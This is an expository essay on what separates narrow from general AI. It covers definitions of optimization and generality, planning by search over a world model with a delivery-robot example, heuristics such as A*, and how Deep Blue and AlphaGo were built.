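# Narrow and general intelligence: problem solvers, search and the limits of "given enough time"

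## What narrow and general mean

A narrow AI system does one task or a few closely related tasks. Standard examples are chess programs, translation programs and self-driving car software. A general system can perform, or learn to perform, a wide range of tasks, and the human mind is the usual model. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) points out that a self-driving car cannot make a legal chess move even with a board in plain view of its camera. Chess programs are also unable to drive.

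A popular account distinguishes narrow from general intelligence by the ability to solve problems. It describes a general system as an optimizer, meaning something that steers outcomes towards those that rank high by some standard. It says such a system could solve any problem given enough time and resources, because it can search through models of the world and possible actions until it finds a plan that works. A narrow system cannot do this outside its own task. Much of this is right, but "optimizer" and "general" each have more than one meaning, and people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is general.

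### An agent, an environment and two coins

Computer scientists often describe such systems as a loop between an agent and an environment. The agent is whatever makes the choices, and the environment is whatever the agent acts on. The agent sends an action to the environment, which returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Then the agent acts again.

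Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the loop in *Universal Intelligence* with the Two Coins Game. On each turn someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The action space, the set of actions the agent can choose from, consists of 0, 1 and 2. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

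With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. Always guessing 1 therefore earns 50 cents a turn on average, and either of the other guesses earns 25. "Always guess 1" is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. In Legg and Hutter's notation this is π(aₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖrₖ), the probability of action aₖ given all observations, rewards and actions up to that point. The notation doesn't specify how the agent computes the rule, which may be simple or elaborate.

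A better player would allow for biased coins. If each coin lands heads with probability p, the probability of two heads is p² and the probability of exactly one is 2p(1 − p), so 2 is the better guess when p exceeds two thirds. An agent that keeps count of the heads can estimate p. It then has a small world model, an internal representation that predicts what follows from an action, and can use it to work out the expected reward of each guess and pick the highest. Search means working out which actions or plans would reach an objective by exploring possibilities, subproblems or constraints, and this is about the smallest possible case of it. In chess the possibilities are long sequences of moves, and no computer can go through them all.

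The objective is the standard that ranks outcomes, here the money won. In Legg and Hutter's account, the agent always tries to get as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns reward, so a new task is a new environment. In these terms, a narrow system does well in one environment or a few similar ones, and a general system does well in many. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

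"Does well" needs a time limit, though. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 on every turn with one that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at turn 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on when the scoring stops, and much of the disagreement over "general" is also about when to stop scoring.

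### Two uses of "optimizer"

On fair coins, an agent that blindly guesses 1 behaves exactly like one that has modelled the coins and compared the guesses, so an observer couldn't tell which of them searches. "Optimizer" might therefore mean a system that reliably pushes its environment in some direction, or one that runs an optimization algorithm internally. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019) separates these meanings.

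Skalse has an example of each without the other. A linear program solver finds the best values for a set of quantities under fixed constraints. It searches, but unless someone connects its output to the world in a rather particular way, nothing outside the computer moves in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement learner, by contrast, may keep nothing but a table with a score for each action in each situation, and adjust the scores as rewards come in. In time it steers its environment quite systematically. Yet it predicts nothing and explores no plans; it reads off the highest score. (A purist could call even that comparison a search, so the line is blurry at the bottom end.)

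Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines optimization by its effect. In *Optimization* (2008), he proposes measuring it by counting the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, then dividing by the total number of possible outcomes. The smaller the fraction, the more powerful the optimizer. Taking the logarithm expresses this power in bits, so a system that exerts 20 bits can hit a one-in-a-million target, because 2²⁰ is about a million. *Measuring Optimization Power* makes explicit that the calculation needs both the system's ranking of outcomes and a way of measuring the space of outcomes.

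The ranking is a problem because an observer with enough freedom in choosing it can describe any behaviour, even a rock's, as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky's answer is that it is useful to treat a system as an optimizer when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its exact internal state. Someone playing a strong chess computer will find it far easier to predict that the computer will win than to predict its moves.

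Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) also identifies optimization by its effects, but looks for robustness instead of improbability. An optimizing system tends towards a small set of target configurations from a wide range of starting points, even when something disturbs it. A building crew counts, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew puts it back. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also counts, though weakly. Flint adds a property he calls retargetability, which bears directly on generality. A tiny change to a few memory registers can give a robot a new place to put a vase, but no comparably tiny change will send the ball to a different spot, because its "objective" is the shape of the valley.

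From here on, "optimizer" means a system that steers outcomes, however it works inside, and "search" means the internal process. The popular account conflates the two, since it treats good results on many tasks as proof that a system is searching. A given system may be doing so, but finding out requires looking inside it.

### Three readings of "general"

People call a system general because it performs many tasks now, because it can learn many tasks, or because it could solve any task given unlimited time, memory and data. A system can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

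A phone with a chess engine, a translator and a route planner can perform many tasks, but it cannot pick up a new one until somebody writes another program. It is a bundle of narrow systems, and general intelligence might be something similar. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes the possibility that a general system is a collection of specialists plus some process that selects, combines or creates them. The phone lacks even the selecting process, because its owner chooses the app. The essay supports this possibility with evidence from the human brain, where damage to one region can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to tell objects apart. It also reports evidence against it, which is that in people born blind the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille.

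A young child can do few of the things an adult can do but can learn many of them. People disagree about whether the child is as intelligent as the adult, and Legg and Hutter think this disagreement is really about time scale. One person wants an agent to handle a task immediately, another allows a short period of learning, and a third asks only that the agent manage it eventually.

Exhaustive search, which tries every candidate answer in turn, will eventually solve any problem that has a finite list of candidates and a way to check whether each one is right. In that respect it is more general than any person. But it learns nothing, so its thousandth problem takes just as long as an equally hard first one, and it is too slow to be useful on hard problems. If one candidate in 2¹⁰⁰ works and the machine tests a billion random candidates a second, the average wait is about 40 trillion years.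 Legg and Hutter conclude that success in the very long run "might not require much intelligence at all".

Large language models, the models behind chatbots, fit the first description most clearly, since one trained model can translate, write code and answer legal questions. It can also learn some new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, so it has some of the child's ability too, though how much has to be measured.

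Published definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide along similar lines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do. OpenAI defines AGI by performance, as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by learning, as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience and prior knowledge a system needs to become good at something new.

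The two sides of a dispute in the same paper seem to be using different readings of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that humans are not general. They note that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, plays badly compared with programs that are not hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected to this line of argument. They held that the brain is general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. On this view, the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt this, and reply that even if it were true, a brain with finite memory, time and attention handles only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

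Both claims could be true, since one sets the limits aside and the other is about what happens within them. But the Hassabis and Musk claim is weaker evidence of the brain's intelligence than it appears. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, including learning programs, and nobody takes that as a sign that the laptop is intelligent. The sections below test the three readings separately, because evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

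### From general programs to "efficient cross-domain optimization"

The founders of AI in the 1950s meant to build something general. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes the field's original promise as machines with intelligence comparable to that of humans. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon named one early program the General Problem Solver. In 1965, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

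By the early 1970s it was clear that researchers had underestimated the difficulty, and funding agencies pressed them for useful applications. Confidence recovered, then collapsed again in the late 1980s. In the 1990s most of the field concentrated on separate problems such as speech recognition, where researchers could check their results and companies could sell them. Chollet suggests that the successes may also have been narrow because researchers could define their goals precisely enough only within a narrow context. This is plausible, since a win at chess is easier to define than coping well with the unfamiliar.

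Once "AI" came to mean mostly single-task programs, people who still held the older ambition needed another term for it. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production and operations, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel reintroduced and popularised the term around 2002. Many writers use the older terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" for narrow and general AI, but the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind and consciousness, which is a separate question.

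Legg and Hutter based their own definition on a survey of what psychologists had said about intelligence. They defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned this into a formula. In October 2008 Yudkowsky offered a similar definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes the chess program, and "efficient" excludes exhaustive search, which would rank highest if only results were measured, as a reader of *Optimization* noted. Yudkowsky's own example of the problem was natural selection. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can, but it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms to do so. On this definition, we learn almost nothing about a system's intelligence from the claim that it could solve any problem given enough time, because the claim removes the limit that "efficient" imposes.

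Deciding how to count the resources is harder. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) gives the working formula as optimization power divided by resources used. The economist Robin Hanson had already objected that such a division makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky thought the second mind was probably better designed.

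A reader of that essay pointed out a problem with measuring in bits. If the task is to write ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different, only all ones or all zeros will do, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song looks much harder, but it scores fewer bits because it has vastly more right answers. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we see the short program at once, and that it would be harder than the second for someone trying digits at random. The reply is reasonable, but it means that bits measure how rare a good answer is, which is only part of what makes a problem difficult.

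Yudkowsky eventually called dividing optimization power by resources "handwaving" and suggested he might have to settle for ranking systems. In such a ranking, if two systems have the same resources, the one that achieves more is more intelligent. If one system achieves more but also uses more resources, there may be no way to say which is more intelligent.

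## Planning by search over a model of the world

In the Two Coins Game a guess has no effect on the next toss, so the player only has to compare three numbers. Most tasks are harder, because early actions limit what later ones can achieve. A driver who takes a wrong turning has to make the next choice from the wrong street. To handle such tasks by search, a system has to compare whole sequences of actions, called plans. A planner is a system that does this before it acts. It needs a world model, an action space, an objective, and a search that connects them.

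Suppose a delivery robot must take a parcel from a depot to a shop in a town with a square grid of streets. The shop is six blocks east and four north of the depot, and the robot's battery lasts for ten one-block moves, which is just enough. A river runs between them, and the only bridge is halfway, three blocks east and two north of the depot. Roadworks block so many streets that only one ten-move route gets through. If the robot tries a blocked street, it wastes a move and stays where it is.

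### The four parts, and what happens when one changes

The robot's world model is a map that, given a corner and a move, predicts the robot's next corner. The action space is north, south, east and west. The objective ranks outcomes in which the parcel reaches the shop above all others. In its simplest form, the search generates a plan of ten moves, traces it on the map, and checks the final corner against the objective. If that corner isn't the shop, it tries another plan. The robot stays in the depot during the search, so a wrong turn uses a little computing time and no battery. Once the robot sets off, it may meet a barrier where the map shows an open street. A sensible design then corrects the map and searches again from the current corner.

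The robot can work in a different town if it is given a map of that town, without changing the other three parts. If the map is wrong, even a perfect search can return a plan that runs into a barrier, because the search tests plans only against the map.

New actions make new outcomes possible, but they also enlarge the search. If the robot could move diagonally as well, it would have eight moves at each corner, and the number of ten-move plans would rise from about a million to more than a billion. An action such as ringing a doorbell would let the robot do something it can't do by driving. The model would then have to cover doorbells too, since the search can't use an action whose effects the model doesn't predict.

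Changing the search does not always change the robot's behaviour. If two searches both find the only open route, the robot follows the same streets, though one search may take a thousand times longer. A worse search can miss the route. For example, a search that always picks the move that brings the robot closest to the shop may well end at the riverbank.

The objective is the easiest part to replace. Someone can change the destination from the shop to the school, or ask for a route that avoids the hospital, without changing the map, the moves or the search. A search process is retargetable if it can accept a new objective without being rebuilt.

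The delivery robot is retargetable but still narrow, because every objective it can accept is about places in a town. Its model contains only streets and corners, so nobody can tell it to keep customers happy. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an essay on how to steer AI systems towards human values, makes this link between model and objective explicit by considering systems with a world model, a general-purpose search, and a "targeting process" that turns things represented in the model into the objective. The broader a system's model, the more objectives it can be given. A planner with a broad model and a replaceable objective is therefore general in the sense that it can perform many tasks, and if it can also extend its own model, in the sense that it can learn them. A chess program may have all four parts and still be narrow, because its model covers only the board and its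 objective is always to win.

The same essay gives a reason why a capable planner would need a replaceable objective even if its final goal never changed. A world model is smaller than the world, so it is always incomplete, and the planner will keep learning more about what leads to what. If the robot learns that pressing a button opens a gate to a short cut, reaching the button becomes a useful step towards the delivery. A search that can aim only at shops cannot use this discovery, and no designer could list every such intermediate goal in advance. This is a good argument that replaceable objectives are useful, but a weaker one that every capable system has one, since a system might get by on a large stock of separate habits.

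### How the number of plans grows

With four choices at each of ten steps, the robot has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans. A computer that checks a million plans a second can check them all in about a second. Twenty steps would take it about 13 days, and thirty steps about 36,500 years. The number of plans grows exponentially because each extra step multiplies it by four. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only five steps further ahead in the same time.

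Knowing about the bridge helps far more. The robot must be at the bridge after five moves, so the search can split the task into getting to the bridge and getting from there to the shop. Each half has 4⁵ = 1,024 plans, for a total of 2,048, which is 512 times fewer than the 4¹⁰ plans for the whole trip. The reduction is larger for longer problems. A task with ten choices at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ plans, but four known stopping points, one every four steps, split it into five searches of 10,000 plans each, or 50,000 in total.

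A subgoal can help even if the search has to find it. Suppose the robot must pass through a particular corner after five moves, but which corner is unknown. Five unobstructed moves can end at no more than 36 corners. Trying each of these as the halfway point would mean checking at most 36 × 2,048 = 73,728 plans, about one-fourteenth as many as listing every full route.

As *My decomposition of the alignment problem* states in general terms, the work for two subproblems adds up instead of multiplying only if they are roughly independent, which depends on the problem and isn't up to the planner. The two halves of the robot's trip are independent because how it reaches the bridge doesn't affect the second half. If it could collect a spare battery on the way to the bridge, the best route there would depend on what came afterwards, and planning the halves separately could give a bad answer.

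The search can also save work by keeping track of corners instead of plans. Many plans pass through the same corner, and after finding the quickest way to it, the search can discard the others. Only 221 corners lie within ten blocks of the depot, so there is little to compute. But if the robot has 20 parcels to deliver and the model must record which of them it has dropped off, each corner comes with 2²⁰ possible combinations, for a total of about 232 million situations. A broader model lets a planner do more, but every added detail multiplies the situations that the search may have to consider.

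### What twenty bits leaves out

Suppose an observer scores the robot on Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, treating each plan as a separate outcome. Only one plan in 1,048,576 delivers the parcel, so finding it scores −log₂(1/1,048,576) = 20 bits. The score is the same whether the robot checks every plan, uses the bridge and checks 2,048, happens to pick the right plan at random, or does no search and follows a route that a programmer stored in its memory.

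A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials. Another suggested distinguishing power, which an observer can see without knowing how a system works, from effort, which depends on the particular search and the resources each step uses. The 20 bits seem best read as a measure of power. They describe the effect, and resources have to be counted separately. As the previous section explained, dividing one by the other to get a single number doesn't work well.

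The score also depends on what an observer counts. If the town reopened every street, the robot would still have to cross by the bridge, but it would have 10 five-move routes to the bridge and 10 from there to the shop. Finding one of these 100 working plans would score only about 13 bits, even if the robot drove the same route as before. If an observer instead counted each of the 221 corners within ten blocks of the depot as an outcome, reaching the right one would score about 8 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, deals with this by stating a baseline, which is the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if the system took no action. This makes the calculation clear, but someone still has to choose the baseline.

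The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that an AI could score thousands of bits more than a person for a solution that is only slightly better, because the score reflects how hard the solution is to find. This is also a problem when outcomes are uncertain. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an uncertain action by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes. A plan with an even chance of delivering the parcel or failing completely scores 10 bits, the same as a plan that is certain to achieve a one-in-1,024 result. Whether the two plans deserve the same score depends on how much the delivery matters, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't show.

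The obvious remedy is to give each outcome a number, called its utility. But the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature, so a sound measure must not change when either does. The review tried measuring every outcome's utility from that of the worst one. This solves the problem, but anyone could then push every score towards zero by adding an imaginary disaster with zero probability to the list of outcomes. The review ended without settling on a satisfactory measure.

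### The General Problem Solver

The robot was given the bridge as a subgoal. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 to find such subgoals by itself. O'Reilly's *GPS*, a textbook chapter on the program, says the aim was a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. GPS was the first program to keep its knowledge of a problem separate from its strategy for solving problems. It was designed so that a user could apply the same solver to a new problem by describing the objects, the operations and the goal.

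GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal and picked out a difference. It looked this up in a table that linked each kind of difference to operations likely to reduce it, which *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a set of university notes, calls a "table of connections". If it could apply one of those operations, it did so and compared again. If the current state didn't meet a condition of the operation, meeting that condition became a subgoal, and GPS ran the same procedure on it.

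The depot and the shop are on opposite sides of the river, which is an important difference for the delivery robot. Crossing the bridge removes that difference, but the robot must be at the bridge to cross it. Working back from what the goal requires, the solver therefore makes reaching the bridge a subgoal. With this halfway point set, it next works on the difference between the depot and the bridge.

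GPS could do this for small, precisely stated problems. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a run in logic. Near the end, the program had to turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". It located the difference in the left half and applied a rule for swapping two terms, and the result matched the goal. Earlier, it had rejected a subgoal because it was no easier than one already on the list, a simple precaution against getting stuck in a loop.

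The program could also solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. But it could not solve real-world problems, partly because somebody had to describe the problem in exact terms first, and few practical problems come in that form. The larger reason was exponential growth. Three discs have 27 legal arrangements, ten have 59,049 and twenty have about 3.5 billion. Means-ends analysis reduces the number of operations worth trying, but rarely to one. Several operations may reduce the same difference, and each may have several conditions, each of which starts another search. The tree of subgoals then grows much as the tree of plans did.

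Reducing differences can also lead a solver the wrong way. If the only bridge lay behind the depot, the robot would have to start by driving away from the shop. A solver that measures only distance would tend to reject that move, so its user would have to supply a table that ranks being on the wrong side of the river above being far away. GPS could accept many kinds of problems, but how well it solved them depended on how informative that table was, and the user had to provide much of the information.

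### Heuristics from easier problems

A heuristic is a rule for judging which options look promising before the search has explored them. GPS's table is one example, and distance to the destination is another. Until the late 1960s, researchers mostly had to choose between methods that guaranteed the best path but might take far too long, and heuristic methods that were quicker but offered no guarantee. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) combined the two in an algorithm called A* ("A star").

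A* gives each place n that it has reached a score, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. At each step, the algorithm takes the unexplored place with the lowest score. If that place is the goal, it stops. Otherwise, it scores the places one move beyond it.

For the robot, h can be the number of blocks to the shop if every street were open. The depot scores 0 + 10 = 10. One block east, the score is 1 + 9 = 10. One block west, it is 1 + 11 = 12, because the robot has used a move and is now further away. A ten-move route exists, so A* will reach the shop before it explores any corner that scores 12. Only the 35 corners in the rectangle between the depot and the shop can score 10, so A* explores at most 35 of the 221 corners within range. There are more than a million possible plans.

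Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds the shortest path if h never overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose the algorithm were about to stop at the goal with a path of length 12 when a path of length 10 exists. Some place on the shorter path must still be waiting to be explored, with a score of at most 10, because g is exact there and h doesn't overestimate. A* picks the lowest score, so it would have explored that place first. They also showed that, under a mild further assumption, no algorithm with the same information and the same guarantee explores fewer places. Setting h to zero everywhere keeps the guarantee but gives the search no direction, so all the gain in efficiency comes from the knowledge of the problem built into h.

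Judea Pearl argued in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics* (1983) that people find heuristics by solving a relaxed problem, an easier version of the original with one or more constraints removed. The robot's estimate, for example, is the exact answer for a town without roadworks or a river. Anything that solves the real problem also solves the relaxed one, so the shortest relaxed solution can't be longer than the shortest real one. An estimate made this way is therefore never too high, as A* requires.

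Pearl's main example was the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty space. One common heuristic counts the tiles that are out of place. A better one adds up how many squares each tile is from its destination. This sum can never exceed the number of moves needed, which is easy to see by imagining that tiles may climb over each other. Each tile could then go straight to its place, and the sum would be exactly the number of moves. Forbidding climbing again can't reduce that number.

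He also proposed that a program could do this mechanically, by systematically deleting constraints from the formal statement of a problem until the rest split into parts it could solve separately. That matters for generality because a heuristic usually works for only one kind of problem. Distance to the destination, for example, doesn't help with scheduling a factory. If a program can generate a suitable heuristic from the description of each new problem, a person doesn't have to supply one, as someone had to for GPS. Planning programs now commonly derive their heuristics automatically, although they still can't solve the worst cases.

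Relaxing a problem doesn't always make it easier to solve. Pearl noted that allowing extra diagonal jumps in the 8-puzzle would shorten the solutions but give the search more moves to consider at each turn, so it might take just as long. Adding constraints sometimes works better when any solution will do. Pearl's claim about how people discover heuristics is also less secure than the mathematics, because his evidence for it was suggestive rather than experimental. He invited readers to invent a heuristic that never overestimates but lacks a related property that relaxed problems guarantee, and predicted that they would struggle.

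### Wentworth's general-purpose search

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought that producing complete candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones is an inefficient way to search, but not the only way. He found that people who argued about search often had different things in mind. Many pictured this process, knew how inefficient it is, and concluded that no successful system would rely on search.

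His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Free time is scarce, so they first look for a gap in their calendar. There are plenty of stores, so they choose the one closest to where they will be before or after the gap. If they are buying frozen food, they also need to go straight home afterward. They leave the exact route and the space in the car for later. At each stage they deal with only one or two constraints, and each constraint rules out a huge number of plans without their having to examine them one by one. This is Pearl's relaxation again, keeping the time constraint at first and restoring the others later.

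Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. We can check whether the search worked by evaluating the plan's consequences, but the search itself need not evaluate consequences at every step. One reader suggested calling it "planning", since "search" suggests particular algorithms such as A*. Wentworth wanted that association, because A* doesn't list whole plans either. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or San Francisco.

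Those shorter trips are path-finding problems too, so the same search can handle them if it accepts a different start and destination. A search that could only find routes to Seattle would need a separate method for reaching Sacramento. Retargetability is therefore useful within a single task as well as between tasks. Wentworth expects training to favour retargetable search partly for this reason. A later section compares that prediction with evidence from neural networks.

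A general-purpose search still needs heuristics, and Wentworth suggests two ways to have them without losing generality. One is to generate them for each problem, as Pearl proposed. The other is to use heuristics that suit an environment and work for many goals within it. "Make for the bridge first" helps the delivery robot whenever its destination is across the river, but is useless in a town without a river. Wentworth argues that such heuristics work for many goals because the main constraints stay the same when the goals change. The river is there whatever the destination, and people who are short of time are short of it for both meetings and holidays. The search can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, such as the route from the depot to the bridge.

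His definition doesn't require the search to solve everything. Some problems that can be stated in a few lines are NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for them. Besides planning, solving a problem also requires gathering information, keeping the model up to date and carrying out the plan. His definition is more modest than the popular idea of solving any problem given enough time, and more useful because it describes a system that could finish.

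A definition based on inputs and outputs doesn't specify how a system produces its plans, so a vast table that listed a good plan for every goal would meet it without any search. Wentworth clearly doesn't have such a table in mind. It would be impossibly large for a broad class of goals, though it may be a better design than search for a small one.

### Alice and Beth

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises a separate list of turns for getting to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map of the town until she knows it.

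Alice has stored a policy for each trip. What she sees at a junction determines what she does, so she doesn't have to predict anything. Beth has a world model and searches it whenever she wants to go somewhere. Given an address that neither has visited, Beth can work out a route, but Alice needs directions. Beth can also plan around rush-hour traffic, and what she knows about streets would help her design the layout of another town.

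The delivery robot's town has 221 corners, which allow 48,620 trips from one corner to another. Alice would need a route for each trip, while Beth needs only the 400 blocks of street that connect the corners. When the council closes a street, Beth changes one entry on her map, but Alice has to relearn every route that used it. The essay uses such cases to argue for judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it already knows.

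Alice is often still the better driver. She may well be faster on the routes she has memorised, since Beth has to spend time planning. If Alice only drives to work and two shops, learning the rest of the map would be wasted effort. Her routes may also be more reliable than Beth's, because after driving to the office two hundred times she has probably found a way to avoid the awkward junction, even if no map marks it. Some decisions also leave no time for planning. A driver who sees a child run into the road needs a stored response.

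Most people combine the two. Beth will soon know the way to her office by heart, and will go back to the map only when something changes. A reader of *My decomposition of the alignment problem* argued that learning can do nearly everything that general-purpose search does, and that search mainly gets the learning started. The reply was that such learning needs either examples of good actions or an environment like chess, where a system can try things out quickly in simulation. Alice can learn a route by following somebody's directions or driving it several times, but she can do neither for a trip that nobody has made before and that she can make only once.

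As with the two coin players, an observer couldn't tell from an ordinary trip to the hardware store which driver had planned the route. The observer could find out by closing a street or changing the destination.

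## How chess, Go, driving and translation systems are built, and why they are narrow

Programs that play chess or Go, drive cars or translate text have most of the delivery robot's parts: an objective, a world model, an action space and a search. People wrote all four by hand in the older programs. Newer programs learn much of this through training, but they are still narrow.

### Chess: Deep Blue

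In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. Its objective was to win, and its action space was the set of legal moves. The rules of chess served as its world model, because they determine which position follows from each move. They don't determine the opponent's choice of move, so Deep Blue assumed the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it. Such a program scores the last position in each line of play and works backwards. On the opponent's turns it takes the lowest score that could follow, and on its own turns it takes the highest.

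*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, counting each player's moves separately. That makes 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³, sequences of moves, so Deep Blue stopped searching each one early and used an evaluation function to estimate who was ahead. Such a function is typically a weighted sum, v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature of the position, such as the number of extra pawns or the safety of the king, and each w sets how much that feature counts.

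People chose the features in the evaluation function. According to IBM's slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, the aim was to include every evaluation term from chess books, plus extra terms to deal with every known weakness of computer players. The finished function had about 8,000 features.

The machine linked 30 computers, each with 16 purpose-built chess chips. The slides give its average speed as 200 million positions a second, but in the match it averaged about 126 million. At the lower speed, it could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, roughly the time available for one move. If it had examined every line, it could have looked only six moves ahead in that time, three by each player.

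Deep Blue could look about twice as far ahead because it used alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level whatever the opponent does. If it then finds that a second move lets the opponent win the program's queen for nothing, it can drop that move without checking the opponent's other replies, because the move is already worse than the first. The result is the same as if the program had checked every line to the same depth. If it happens to examine the best moves first, a search 12 moves deep takes only about as much work as an ordinary search 6 moves deep.

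Alpha-beta search isn't specific to chess, and the strongest programs for shogi (Japanese chess) long used it too. But the rest of Deep Blue was specific to chess. Each chip held a chess move generator and an evaluation function for chess positions, so a change in the rules would probably have required new hardware. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that Deep Blue couldn't play checkers, a simpler game. Alpha-beta search would have suited checkers well, but Deep Blue had neither the rules of checkers nor any features for judging checkers positions.

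### Go: from AlphaGo to MuZero

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. With about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, there are about 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves, too many for a program to search them all. Go programs also lacked a good evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is ahead, and this was at least as serious an obstacle. A chess program can make a useful estimate by counting pieces, but nobody had found a comparably good formula for Go.

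DeepMind's AlphaGo learned its evaluation from examples, using two kinds of neural network. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. Both are heuristics in the sense of the previous section, although they come from training rather than from an easier version of the problem.

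Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games people played online. In positions it had not seen, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier program. A copy of this network then played games against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

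The team first tried training the value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network largely memorised who won, which was easier than learning to judge the position. The team then trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by simulating many lines of play. In each simulation, the program starts from the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a probability of 0.5 and nine visits has a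 bonus proportional to 0.05, while an untried move with a probability of 0.1 has one proportional to 0.1. The search therefore chooses the untried move unless the first move's Q is enough higher to outweigh the difference in bonuses.

When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it once with the value network and once by quickly playing the game out to the end. It averages the two scores and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. After thousands of simulations, it plays the move it has visited most.

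The policy network trained on human games worked better in this search than the copy trained further by self-play, even though the copy had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had taught the copy to favor a single best one.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It later beat two of the world's leading players, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, according to notes from the University of Alberta.

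AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, without human games. In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that they had also removed AlphaGo's hand-designed input features and quick play-outs, and merged its two networks into one. The new network's input was limited to the stones on the board, now and a few moves earlier, and its parameters were random at the start.

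The search then acted as the network's teacher. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which usually produced a better choice than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term punishes wrong forecasts. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's probabilities π. The network thus learned to guess at once what the search had taken 1,600 simulations to find, and a better network made the next search better still. This is how Beth comes to know the way to her office by heart, except that AlphaGo Zero kept searching as well.

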